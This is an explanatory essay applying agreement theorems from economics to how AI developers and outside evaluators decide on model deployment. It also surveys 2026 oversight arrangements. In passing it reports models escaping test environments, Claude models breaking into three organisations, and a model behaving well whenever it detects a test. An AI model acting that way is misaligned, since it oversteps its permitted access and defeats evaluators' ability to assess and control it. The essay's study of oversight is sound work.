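# Can AI developers and outside evaluators agree on deployment when each has private information?

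## The deployment decision and what each side knows

After training a new AI model, the company that built it (the developer) has to decide whether to deploy it. Deployment means making the model available, either to everyone or to a limited group such as a few business customers. An evaluator is an outside body, such as a government institute, a non-profit research group or a private testing firm, that tests the model or reviews the developer's evidence about it. Before Anthropic launched Fable 5, one of its most capable models, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations joined the company's staff in spending thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

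A developer and an evaluator may disagree about releasing the same model, often because each has seen evidence the other has not. They may also weigh a harmful release against a needless delay differently, and some disagreements would remain even if they shared everything they knew. Economists have studied these possibilities since the 1970s, mostly for traders, insurers and sellers of used cars, and their theorems give fairly exact conditions under which rational parties must reach the same opinion. Applying the theorems to AI requires some care in specifying who decides and who knows what.

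### Testers, reviewers and gatekeepers

An evaluator acting as a tester runs experiments on the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, calls this robustness assessment. The testers choose their own methods and may attack the model's safeguards with techniques a malicious user would try. This produces new evidence, which the developer does not have until the tester shares it. The Forum also describes a more limited arrangement, "supplementation", in which the developer brings in specialists to design a test in an unfamiliar field or to add staff during a busy period. These specialists work more or less as part of the developer's staff and would rarely learn anything the developer does not know.

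A reviewer works from the developer's evidence instead. It may rerun the developer's tests, usually those with results that were surprising or close to a danger threshold. It may ask whether a test measures the right thing, for example whether questions about pathogens measure the ability to make weapons or only general knowledge of microbiology. Or it may look for weak steps in the whole argument from the test results to the conclusion that release is safe. The Forum acknowledges that someone who examines only a test's design will not catch mistakes in how it was run, and that documents describe a safeguard as its engineers intended it, which may differ from how it operates. A reviewer also depends on the developer for its material. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that developers typically grant access to non-public information through one-off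 contracts and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment.

A gatekeeper can stop the release. The Forum's scheme gives no outsider this power, because outside assessment complements the developer's internal process and does not replace it. Proposals for gatekeepers tend to have one body assess the model and another decide whether to block it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in June 2026 that the government should be able to block a model that presents unacceptable risks "in light of third-party assessment" (quoted by the law professor Rozenshtein in Lawfare). A California state report of November 2026 proposes a similar design, in which licensed private verifiers would test models and send regulators their unredacted findings, and state officials could order an immediate halt in an emergency. The report is not binding and the state does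 not currently have this power, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Under either proposal, the body with the veto would have to rely on another body's account of the evidence.

### Who decides today

In most cases the developer decides whether to deploy a model. Its teams measure what the model can do, add safeguards if it crosses a danger threshold, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Developers sometimes decide against release. In September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers voiced safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In an essay on 30 November, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of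 advanced AI models to improve safety*. He also called for mandatory testing by government agencies or third parties.

The main exception is the European Union. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it can also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

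It is less clear how much of a gatekeeper this makes the Commission in practice. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). By early December, the only steps it was publicly known to have taken were requests for information. It sent the first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November it put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped their test environments. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, says that investigations are possible and points out that the EU's AI Act already obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them.

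The United States is harder to classify. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers may give the government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly disclaims any mandatory licence or preclearance. Ten days later, the government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for every customer to comply. Fortune (2026) reported that access to Fable 5 returned about two weeks later, after the government relaxed the controls.

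Meanwhile, officials had asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its GPT-5.6 model. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request to an American company before a release. OpenAI complied, but wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that by July the White House was choosing which organisations could use the newest models, though an official denied that it approves releases.

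The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that these steps together amount to licensing. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but its complaint about secrecy is justified. In mid-October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*, the government had still not published its framework, and outsiders did not know which models it covered. The formal rules had not changed by late November. Tam, in *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the rules, describes federal safeguards as largely voluntary and the bills for mandatory evaluation before deployment as not yet law. California makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, but none of these requirements gives anyone a veto over deployment. American developers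 therefore still decide whether to deploy, knowing that the government has intervened before.

### What each side knows alone

Private information is evidence that one party has and the other lacks. The developer usually has more of it. It knows how it trained the model and with how much computing power, what its internal tests found, and what its unreleased models can do. Brundage and colleagues list model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power and governance records among the non-public information an auditor would need to see. They add that public documents rarely give enough detail for an outsider to tell the exact conditions under which a company ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld a bad result.

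But developers don't always know what is in the records they hold. According to KTVU, Anthropic's staff went back through 141,000 evaluation runs before determining that its Claude models had broken into three organisations. ECO reports that Virkkunen said the companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing.

The evaluator knows its own tests and keeps some of them secret so that developers cannot train a model to pass them. The American executive order provides for one such test, a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, and agencies are to share its results with developers "as appropriate". The Frontier Model Forum concedes that in classified or highly specialised fields the developer may have neither the data nor the expertise. An evaluator that works with several companies also knows how rival models did on the same tests, including models not yet on the market,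 and can tell whether an alarming result is unusual. A developer can compare its model only with those its rivals have released. Such comparisons are safest within one evaluator's tests, because the field has few technical standards and assessors design their studies differently.

Both sides in the dispute over Fable 5 had private information. Anthropic had the results of the pre-launch testing and said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that gets around the safeguards across a wide range of requests. The government believed it knew of a way around the safeguards but gave no specifics in its letter. According to Anthropic, officials had until then described their evidence only verbally. The company studied a report it believed was the basis for the order and concluded that other models on the market could do the same things.

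### Beliefs before and after the evidence

A party's prior is the probability it assigns to a claim, here that the model is dangerous, before considering its evidence. Its posterior is the probability it assigns afterwards. A rational party updates by Bayes' rule, so evidence raises its probability of danger to the extent that a dangerous model was more likely than a safe one to produce that evidence. Two parties have a common prior if they would assign the same probabilities given the same information. Any difference between their posteriors then comes from a difference in evidence.

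A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose the evaluator emails a test result to the developer, who reads it. Both now know the result, but the evaluator cannot be sure that the developer opened the message. If the developer replies, the evaluator no longer has that doubt, but the developer may wonder whether the reply arrived. Each further confirmation leaves its sender with the same doubt. If the evaluator had instead read the result aloud in a meeting with the developer, it would have become common knowledge at once.

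### The risk threshold

Probabilities alone do not settle whether to deploy. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous. Deploying a safe model brings a gain *G*, deploying a dangerous one brings a loss *L*, and withholding the model brings nothing either way. The expected value of deploying is then

(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L*

which is positive when *G* is greater than *p* × (*G* + *L*), that is, when

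*p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

The fraction on the right is the risk threshold. A party prefers to deploy if the probability of danger is below this threshold, and is indifferent if the two are equal. The threshold depends only on the ratio of loss to gain. If a dangerous release is 19 times as bad for a party as a safe release is good, the party's threshold is 1/20, or 5%. If the loss is four times the gain, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%.

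The rule leaves out options that real developers have, such as delaying a release, adding safeguards or starting with a small group of customers. It also leaves out the possibility that a dangerous model may earn money for a while before anything goes wrong, which would make *L* smaller for the developer. Even with these additions, a party's threshold would still depend on what it stands to gain and lose, and its posterior on what it has seen.

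### Two tests of one model

Suppose a model has a 10% prior probability of being dangerous, and the developer and the evaluator each run one test on it. Each test comes out red with probability 80% if the model is dangerous and 20% if it is safe; otherwise it comes out green. The two results are independent given whether the model is dangerous. This assumption rules out a shared blind spot, such as both tests missing a dangerous model because it behaves well whenever it detects a test.

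A prior of 10% means odds of 1 to 9 that the model is dangerous. A red result is four times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one, so each red multiplies the odds by four. Likewise, each green divides them by four. After one red, the odds are 4 to 9, a probability of 4/13, or 30.8%.

| Evidence | Odds of danger | Posterior | Chance of this evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test, green | 1 to 36 | 2.7% | 74% |
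| One test, red | 4 to 9 | 30.8% | 26% |
| Two tests, both green | 1 to 144 | 0.7% | 58% |
| Two tests, one of each | 1 to 9 | 10% | 32% |
| Two tests, both red | 16 to 9 | 64% | 10% |

The tests are independent given whether the model is dangerous, but each party can still infer something about the other's result from its own. Before any testing, the developer puts a 26% probability on the evaluator's test coming out red. After the developer's own test comes out red, that probability rises to 38%, because the model is now more likely to be dangerous.

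The evaluator counts a gain of 1 from a safe release and a loss of 19 from a dangerous one, so it favours release only if the probability of danger is below 5%. The developer counts a gain of 1 and a loss of 4, perhaps because much of the harm would fall on other people, so its threshold is 20%. The prior, the accuracy of the tests and both thresholds are common knowledge, but each side's test result, green or red, is private. If the developer's test is green and the evaluator's is red, the developer puts the probability of danger at 2.7% and would release the model, while the evaluator puts it at 30.8% and would not. If they share their results, the two cancel and both sides return to the prior of 10%.

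## When rational parties must agree about the risk

In the two-test example, the developer puts the probability of danger at 2.7% after a green result, and the evaluator puts it at 30.8% after a red one. Neither has made a mistake, but they can hold these figures only until they compare them. The game theorist Robert Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then the posteriors are equal.

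### The premises

The common prior in the theorem assigns a probability to every possible state of the world, including what each party will observe. In the two-test example, it covers the accuracy of both tests as well as the 10% chance of danger. Aumann took the premise of a common prior from the economist John Harsanyi, who held that people have no rational basis for different probabilities if they have always had exactly the same information.

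The parties must also update by Bayes' rule on everything they have observed, and both posteriors must be common knowledge. The observations themselves can stay private, so the theorem can apply even if the developer does not know whether the evaluator's test came out red or green.

Both parties must also estimate the probability of the same event. If the developer estimates the chance that a model would help a novice build a weapon, and the evaluator estimates the chance that it would help an expert, their figures can differ indefinitely without the two parties disagreeing.

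Rational parties can know each other's risk estimates and still disagree. Aumann gives a counterexample that can be adapted to a developer and an evaluator. Suppose a model is in one of four equally likely conditions, numbered 1 to 4, and is dangerous in conditions 1 and 4. The developer can tell only whether the condition is 1 or 2, on the one hand, or 3 or 4, on the other. The evaluator can tell only whether it is condition 4. The true condition is 1.

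The developer has narrowed the possibilities to conditions 1 and 2, one of which is dangerous, and puts the risk at 50%. The evaluator has narrowed them to 1, 2 and 3 and puts it at 33%. They differ even though each knows the other's figure. The developer knows the evaluator's because it would be 33% in either condition 1 or condition 2, and the evaluator knows the developer's because it would be 50% in any condition. However, the evaluator cannot rule out condition 3, in which the developer would not know whether the evaluator's figure was 33% or 100%.

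Examples of disagreement exist for any finite number of levels of knowledge, so adding a few more levels does not guarantee agreement. Brandenburger, Contreras-Tejada and colleagues (2023) point this out in *Agreement and Disagreement in a Non-Classical World*, a paper on whether the theorem survives in quantum settings.

### The proof

A state of the world is a complete description of the model and of what both parties have observed. Each party's evidence sorts the possible states into groups, called the cells of its information partition. The party learns only which cell contains the true state. In the four-condition example, the developer's cells are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and the evaluator's are {1, 2, 3} and {4}.

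Start with the developer's cell that contains the true state. Add every evaluator cell that overlaps it, then every developer cell that overlaps those, and continue until nothing new comes in. Call the resulting set *P*. The starting cell holds the states that the developer considers possible. The overlapping evaluator cells bring in whatever, for all the developer knows, the evaluator considers possible, and so on up the levels. A fact is therefore common knowledge exactly when it is true in every state in *P*. The rest of the proof is short:

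1. Suppose it is common knowledge that the developer's posterior is *q*. Then the probability of danger is *q* within every developer cell in *P*.
2. *P* consists entirely of such cells, so the probability of danger in *P* as a whole is an average of figures that all equal *q*. It is therefore *q*.
3. *P* also consists entirely of evaluator cells. If it is common knowledge that the evaluator's posterior is *r*, the same averaging shows that the probability of danger in *P* is *r*.
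4. The probability of danger in *P* is a single number, so *q* = *r*.

In the four-condition example, *P* contains all four conditions. The developer's posterior is 50% in every condition. The evaluator's is 33% in three conditions and 100% in the fourth, which averages 50%, as the proof requires. Because the evaluator's posterior varies within *P*, it is not common knowledge and need not equal the developer's.

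### Exchanging probabilities

Aumann wrote that two people's posteriors become common knowledge if they "tell each other their posteriors and trust each other". But hearing the other's posterior may change one's own, so they may have to continue the exchange. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) studies this process. After each announcement, the listener rules out every state in which the speaker would have announced a different posterior, recalculates, and replies.

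In the two-test example, the parties agree after one round. The developer's 2.7% can come only from a green result and the evaluator's 30.8% only from a red one. Announcing the figures therefore reveals both results, and both parties move to 10%.

The agreed figure differs from the midpoint of the two opening figures, which would be 16.7%. If both tests had come out red, both parties would have started by announcing 30.8% and then moved to 64%, so parties who start with the same figure may still have to revise it. *Aumann-agreement is common*, an essay on a web forum, describes this process as "pooling, not moderation" because each party adds the other's evidence to its own, and the result can be more extreme than either opening figure.

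They need to know where the figures came from, though. Suppose the evaluator ran no test of its own and only reviewed the developer's red result. Both again announce 30.8%, but they now have only one red result between them, so both should keep that estimate. Aumann's theorem implicitly assumes that the information partitions are common knowledge, meaning that each party knows what kinds of evidence the other could have had. He argued that this assumption loses no generality, because a complete description of a state already includes how each person receives information. That is true of the mathematics, but real parties may lack such a description. *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement*, another forum essay, observes that each party must know the other's partition exactly, and that one error in the chain of inferences ruins the exchange. It recommends sharing the underlying information instead.

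There can be good reasons to share only the figures, such as keeping test questions secret. In the two-test example, the figures are enough to combine the evidence. The developer can work out from the 30.8% that the evaluator's evidence multiplies the odds of danger by four, and apply that factor to its own odds without knowing how many tests the evaluator ran. This assumes that the two parties' evidence is independent given the model's condition.

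Sometimes the figure carries less information than this. In Aumann's example, two people estimate the chance that a coin's next toss will be heads, and both start by considering every possible bias equally likely. Someone who has seen three heads and a tail says 2/3, and so does someone who has seen a single head. Suppose the person with three heads and a tail hears the other say 1/3. If the other has seen a single tail, the combined evidence gives 4/7, or 57%. If the other has seen one head and three tails, it gives 50%. When neither knows how many tosses the other saw, each must revise provisionally and announce a new estimate. Aumann's theorem implies that the announcements continue until the estimates are equal.

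Reaching agreement may involve repeating an estimate, which can look like obstinacy. In the four-condition example, the developer opens with 50%, which it would have said in any condition, so the evaluator learns nothing from it. The evaluator replies with 33%, which rules out condition 4. The developer repeats 50%. If the true condition were 3, the developer would now know it and say 0%, so the evaluator rules out condition 3 and changes its own estimate to 50%.

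Such an exchange always ends in agreement if the number of possible states is finite. Each announcement either rules out some states or gives the listener no new information. Eventually announcements stop ruling out states, at which point the posteriors are common knowledge and must be equal. But agreement can take a long time. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that for any number of rounds, there is a case in which both parties repeat the same conflicting figures until the last round and then agree.

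Forty years later, the same two economists proved a stronger result in *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023). Any finite series of alternating estimates could be the start of a conversation between two rational people with a common prior, unless one claims complete certainty and the other does not immediately agree. In one of their examples, the two people announce 25% four times in a row and then both jump to 75%. Repeated disagreement between a developer and an evaluator therefore does not prove that either is irrational, and they may still be learning from each other even while their figures stay the same.

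### Agreement without pooled evidence

In describing the economists Cowen and Hanson's case against agreeing to disagree, Econlib quotes them as saying that another person's opinion is "a powerful summary of everything that person knows." That summary is not always complete.

Suppose a model has two safeguards, A and B, and exactly one is off. A known attack works only if a particular one of the two is off. The developer knows only which safeguard is off, and the evaluator knows only which one must be off for the attack to work. All four combinations are equally likely.

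The developer knows which safeguard is off, and the evaluator knows which one the attack needs off. Each puts the chance that the attack works at 50%, whichever safeguard it is. Since both would give 50% in every possible state, their estimates are already common knowledge, and announcing them reveals nothing. The parties agree, as Aumann's theorem requires, but if the developer named the safeguard that is off, the evaluator would know whether the attack works.

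According to Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, cases like this are rare. For almost all priors, a single exchange of figures takes the parties to the posterior they would have reached by sharing everything. Changing the numbers slightly shows why. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the attack needs A off. A developer who knows that A is off now says 60%, and one who knows that B is off says 40%, so the evaluator can work out from the figure which safeguard is off.

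This is less reassuring than it sounds, because it depends on the parties announcing exact figures. If the probability is 51% instead of 60%, the developer will say either 51% or 49%, and rounding either figure to "about half" tells the evaluator nothing. Rounding therefore makes the exceptional case much more common. When a developer and an evaluator each hold half of an answer, agreement on a rounded figure is weak evidence that they have learned everything they could from their combined information.

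### Almost common knowledge

Common knowledge, strictly defined, is very hard to create. Even reading a result aloud in a meeting doesn't quite create it, as *Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2024) explains. Suppose the evaluator sends a message that takes either one or two seconds to arrive, and the developer doesn't know when it was sent. After two seconds, the evaluator knows that the message has arrived. But it may have only just arrived, in which case the developer thinks the evaluator may have sent it one second ago and so may not yet know that it has arrived. Each further level of knowledge takes another second, and common knowledge requires infinitely many levels. Small delays in a video call have the same effect, so nothing new that anyone says there becomes common knowledge.

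Gonczarowski and Moses treat this as a fault in the definition of common knowledge. Their definition is based on what the evaluator knows when it sends the message and what the developer knows when it receives it, even if these moments differ. Common knowledge in this looser sense still implies agreement, and posteriors in the exchange that Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis studied still become equal when messages have small delays. So uncertain timing alone is no reason for a developer and an evaluator to disagree.

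Doubt about what the other party believes is more serious. Brandenburger and colleagues show that, in ordinary probability theory, Aumann's theorem still holds if the parties are certain of each other's posteriors, meaning they assign them probability 1, without strictly knowing them. If the parties are less than certain, some disagreement becomes possible.

Game theorists use common *p*-belief, an approximation of common knowledge, to limit how far two parties' posteriors can differ. A fact is common *p*-belief if both parties give it a probability of at least *p*, both give a probability of at least *p* to the fact that they both do so, and so on without end. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, proved that if two posteriors are common *p*-belief, they can differ by at most 2(1 − *p*). Neeman (1996), in *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results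 with Common p-Beliefs*, lowered this limit to 1 − *p* and showed that no smaller limit holds in general.

| Level of common belief, *p* | Largest gap, Monderer and Samet | Largest gap, Neeman |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.2 points | 0.1 points |
| 99% | 2 points | 1 point |
| 95% | 10 points | 5 points |
| 90% | 20 points | 10 points |
| 72% | 56 points | 28 points |
| 50% | 100 points (no limit) | 50 points |

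Neeman's proof adapts Aumann's averaging argument. Let *x* be the probability of danger in the states where both parties' beliefs fit the description. Each party gives those states a probability of at least *p*. Its posterior probability of danger is therefore at least *p* × *x*, the value if danger were impossible in all other states, and at most *p* × *x* + (1 − *p*), the value if danger were certain in them. Both posteriors lie in this interval, so they differ by at most 1 − *p*.

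The developer's and evaluator's estimates in the two-test example are 28 points apart, so they cannot be common *p*-belief for any *p* above about 72%. If two rational parties with a common prior remain that far apart, there must be considerable doubt somewhere in the chain of beliefs about each other's beliefs.

For small risks the limits are rather loose, because they apply to the difference between the posteriors, not their ratio. With *p* at 99%, one party may put the risk at 0.1% and the other at 1.1%, which is eleven times as high. Neeman's own example shows that the gap can occur at very low probabilities, where it matters most for safety. Applied to an AI model, with *p* at 95%, the example assumes a 4.8% chance that the model has a serious flaw, which the developer would certainly have noticed and the evaluator would not. There is another 4.8% chance that the evaluator's tests have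 proved the model safe. In the remaining cases, about 90%, the model has no flaw but the evaluator has no proof.

Suppose one of these remaining cases is the true one. The developer has found no flaw and puts the risk at 0%. The evaluator, with no proof of safety, puts it at 5%. Each is 95% confident of the other's figure, 95% confident that the other is this confident, and so on. The gap exists only because they have been guessing at each other's beliefs, so it would close immediately if the developer announced its 0% and the evaluator believed it.

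Common *p*-belief is a stronger condition than approximate agreement needs. Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, shows that it is enough for the fact to be common *p*-belief when the parties ignore some of their information. This condition is weaker because extra information can undermine common belief. Two parties, A and B, with no private information may both be nearly sure of something and nearly sure that the other is too. If each then receives a private clue, A has to wonder what B's clue suggested and what B thinks A's clue suggested, and B has to wonder the same about A. Common belief can then collapse even though the fact is as likely as before. Morris's weaker condition can still hold in such cases, and he shows that it is both necessary and sufficient for approximate agreement.

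### The cost of reaching agreement

An exchange that must end may still take too long to be practical. In 2005 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proved an upper bound on its length for parties who share a common prior and need only come within some tolerance ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) uses a form of the theorem in which the number of messages two parties in direct contact need grows no faster than 1/(δε)², regardless of how much they know.

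With a tolerance of five percentage points and a 10% chance of failure, the formula gives 40,000 messages, up to a constant factor. Tightening the tolerance to one point raises this to a million. These are worst-case upper limits. The developer and evaluator in the two-test example need only one message each.

Nayebi extends the analysis to many parties and many questions, and drops the common prior. His paper is about people and AI systems trying to agree on objectives, but an objective in his framework can be any quantity between 0 and 1 that depends on an unknown state. The probability that a model is dangerous in a particular field, such as biology or hacking, would qualify. He proves that with *N* parties and *M* objectives there are cases in which every possible method of communication needs at least on the order of

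*M* × *N*² × log(1/ε)

bits. For one developer, one evaluator and one question, with a tolerance of one point, this comes to about 27 bits, again up to a constant. That is less than a computer normally uses to store a four-letter word. With four parties and five kinds of risk, the minimum is twenty times as large. This is still small, so for a handful of organisations the lower limit is no real obstacle. It would matter if thousands of parties had to agree on thousands of objectives.

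Nayebi also gives a procedure that is sure to work, and its ceiling is much higher. The number of messages grows no faster than

*M* × *N*² × *D* + *M*³ × *N*⁷ / (ε²δ²),

where *D* is the number of possible states in the largest task. The term with *D* comes from the missing common prior: the parties exchange messages until a single prior could account for all their current beliefs, and only then work towards agreement. If a state is a full record of what a user asked and what a model did, *D* is enormous, and rare hazards make it larger. The other term grows by a factor of 128 whenever the number of parties doubles.

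All of this assumes honest parties. In Nayebi's basic model, everyone is fully rational, messages arrive intact, the information partitions are common knowledge, and there is no adversary. He remarks that strategic misreporting could only make agreement harder, so his minimum applies to honest parties. A developer and an evaluator who can show each other their results may do much better than his procedure, because they do not have to infer the evidence from a long series of estimates.

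### Why people still disagree

People do disagree, sometimes for years and while fully aware of each other's opinions. Aumann raised this objection himself. Since the theorem follows from its premises, at least one premise must fail in every such case, though not always the same one.

Often the posteriors are not common knowledge because the parties have not compared them. *Aumann-agreement is common* points out that people's probabilities differ in this way all the time and that hardly anyone notices. For example, a traveller who doesn't know when a ferry leaves assigns different probabilities from the ferry company, then reads the timetable and adopts the company's figures. Nobody would call this a disagreement, because it is over in seconds. People use the word for differences that survive conversation, so their idea of disagreement comes from cases in which the theorem's premises fail.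 This explains how the theorem can be right and still seem absurd, although the essay relies on everyday anecdotes and doesn't measure how common each kind of difference is.

Parties that still disagree after talking often distrust each other. Announcing a posterior makes it common knowledge only if the listener believes the announcement. A developer that would profit from a release has a reason to understate the risk, and an evaluator that expects this will discount what the developer says. Each then knows what the other has announced but not what the other thinks.

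An announcement may also be honest but impossible to interpret. Even if Anthropic had fully believed the government was sincere in the dispute over Fable 5, it could not have calculated how much to change its own view in response, because it could only guess at the government's evidence.

Aumann's own answer to the objection is that people who respect each other's judgement may still suspect each other of errors in updating to their posteriors, such as the systematic biases that the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman had documented. He also cites Tversky's suggestion that people may disregard information they find unpleasant. Even an unfounded suspicion is enough to block agreement. A developer that thinks its evaluator always overreacts to red results will not move all the way to 10%, even if the evaluator has applied Bayes' rule perfectly.

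The common prior can fail in a similar way. The philosophy paper *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* argues that the usual case for a common prior supports only the claim that rational people update from it, not that they know this about each other. Suppose the evaluator started at 10% and moved to 30.8% after a red result, but the developer suspects that it started at 30.8% and has found nothing since. The developer will then learn little from the evaluator's figure.

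Alternatively, the parties may have different priors, in which case no exchange of evidence is guaranteed to bring them to agreement. Aumann conceded that, because people disagree so strongly, his theorem might count as evidence against Harsanyi's view, but he thought the evidence inconclusive because people might be biased. *Public Disagreement* (2012), an economics paper on social groups with different beliefs, notes that these differences can persist even when they are public knowledge, which appears to conflict with the common-prior assumption.

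An outsider who watches one conversation usually can't tell which of these explanations is right, because almost any finite exchange of figures could come from two rational parties with a common prior. A long record of paired estimates is more informative. In *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs*, Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2020) work out which patterns of estimates two such parties could produce. If one party estimated 20% exactly when the other estimated 40%, private evidence could not explain the gap, because each party could infer the other's figure from its own and the gap would be common knowledge. A developer and an evaluator who showed this pattern over many models would have to differ in something other than what they had observed.

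## From agreement about risk to agreement about deployment

Even after the developer and the evaluator in the two-test example agree on a 10% probability of danger, they still disagree about deployment, because the developer would deploy at any probability below 20% and the evaluator only below 5%. Aumann's theorem covers only their agreement on the probability, not the decision they base on it.

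### A theorem about decisions

Jonathan Cave in 1983 and Michael Bacharach in 1985 independently extended the theorem from probabilities to decisions. A decision can be any choice that depends on what a party knows, such as deploying the model, withholding it or releasing it to a hundred customers. Samet (2010), in *Agreeing to disagree: The non-probabilistic case*, gives the two premises of their result. The parties must be like-minded, meaning they would make the same decision given the same information, and their decision rule must satisfy the sure-thing principle. If both premises hold and the parties' decisions are common knowledge, the decisions are the same.

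Under the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, a party that would make the same choice whichever of several mutually exclusive facts it learned should make that choice without learning which one is true. *Agreeing to Disagree: A Survey* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1997) illustrates this with a detective who would arrest the butler whether a bloodstain was of type A, B, AB or O, so she doesn't need to send the stain to the laboratory.

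A risk threshold satisfies the principle because the present probability of danger is an average of the possible later ones. Suppose the evaluator approves a release when its probability of danger is below 5%, and it is waiting for a test result. If its probability will be below 5% whatever the test result is, it is already below 5%, and the evaluator can approve the release now. Likewise, if its probability will be above 5% whatever the result is, it is already above 5%. Two parties who use thresholds are like-minded if they have the same threshold and a common prior.

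The description of the decision has to be complete, though. Suppose a party would stop testing whether the next result put the risk at 1% or at 90%. It may still have good reason to run the test, because it would deploy the model at 1% and withhold it at 90%. A developer that already has the result may therefore stop testing while an evaluator that lacks it wants to continue, and this difference can be common knowledge even if the two are like-minded.

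The proof follows Aumann's. Let *P* again be the set of states that the parties' common knowledge leaves open, and suppose it is common knowledge that the developer would deploy and the evaluator would withhold. *P* consists of developer cells, and the developer deploys in every one of them. By the sure-thing principle, the developer's rule must prescribe deployment for someone who knows only that the true state is in *P*. But *P* also consists of evaluator cells, and the evaluator withholds in every one of them, so the evaluator's rule must prescribe withholding for the same person. Like-minded parties have the same rule, which cannot prescribe both, so their disagreement cannot be common knowledge.

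If the developer and the evaluator in the two-test example both had a threshold of 20%, they would agree after one round of announcements. The developer would say that it favoured deployment and the evaluator would say that it did not, which would reveal the developer's green result and the evaluator's red one. Both would then estimate the risk at 10% and favour deployment. If both had a threshold of 5%, the same announcements would lead both to oppose deployment.

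Announcing a decision can reveal much less than announcing a probability, so like-minded parties who exchange only decisions can agree on one that both would reject if they saw all the evidence. Suppose both thresholds are 50%. A single red result gives a probability of only 30.8%, so each party would deploy whatever its own test showed, and the announcements reveal nothing about the results. The parties agree to deploy even when both tests are red and the combined probability is 64%. If both thresholds are 1%, they always withhold, even in the 58% of cases where both tests are green and the combined probability is 0.7%.

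### Decisions based on impossible knowledge

In 1990 Moses and Nachum found a flaw in the premises. Like-mindedness compares what two parties would do with the same information, but one party may have information that the other could never have. In the four-condition example, the developer always knows whether the condition is in the first pair (1 or 2) or the second (3 or 4). When the evaluator has narrowed the condition to 1, 2 or 3, it does not know which pair the condition is in, but it knows that the developer does. The developer could never have exactly this information, because it would have to know that it knows the pair while not knowing the pair.

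The sure-thing principle has the same problem, because it requires a decision from a developer that does not know the pair. Tarbush (2013) explains in *Agreeing on decisions* that Bacharach's premises require a party to make decisions based on information that is meaningless to it.

Moses and Nachum's counterexample has two detectives, Columbo and Maigret, and three suspects, A, B and C. Under police procedure, a detective who has ruled out exactly one suspect arrests whichever of the other two comes first in the alphabet, and a detective who has ruled out nobody makes no arrest. It is common knowledge that Maigret has no clues and that Columbo has ruled out either B or C. Columbo will therefore arrest A in either case. Knowing this doesn't help Maigret rule anyone out, so he still decides against an arrest. The detectives follow the same procedure and know each other's decisions, yet they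 disagree.

Samet replies with an interpersonal sure-thing principle, which avoids asking what a party would do with information it could not have. Under this principle, a party that knows another's decision, and knows that the other has at least as much information, makes the same decision. Maigret violates the principle because he knows that Columbo has all the information he has and more.

This principle alone is not enough, because it does not apply when each party knows something the other does not, as is usually the case with a developer and an evaluator. Samet therefore adds the condition that it must be possible to introduce a newcomer who never knows anything the others do not, and to give the newcomer a decision that still satisfies the principle.

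To prove the theorem, suppose the newcomer knows only what is common knowledge between the developer and the evaluator. If both of their decisions are common knowledge, the newcomer knows them. The newcomer also knows that the developer is at least as well informed, and so makes the same decision as the developer. The same reasoning applies to the evaluator. The newcomer makes only one decision, so the developer and the evaluator must have made the same decision.

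Tarbush offers another repair, which adds imaginary states in which a party is secretly more ignorant than it really is. *Agreeing on Decisions*, by Aumann and Hart, avoids the flaw with its own formulation.

Moses and Nachum's objection matters little for parties who use risk thresholds. The probability of danger in *P* is a definite number even if neither party could ever know only that the state is in *P*, so the averaging argument still holds. The objection matters more for procedures in which the action depends on how far an investigation has got. For example, a company might disable one of three suspect components once its engineers have cleared another, and otherwise change nothing. Two teams that followed this procedure could end up in the same position as Columbo and Maigret.

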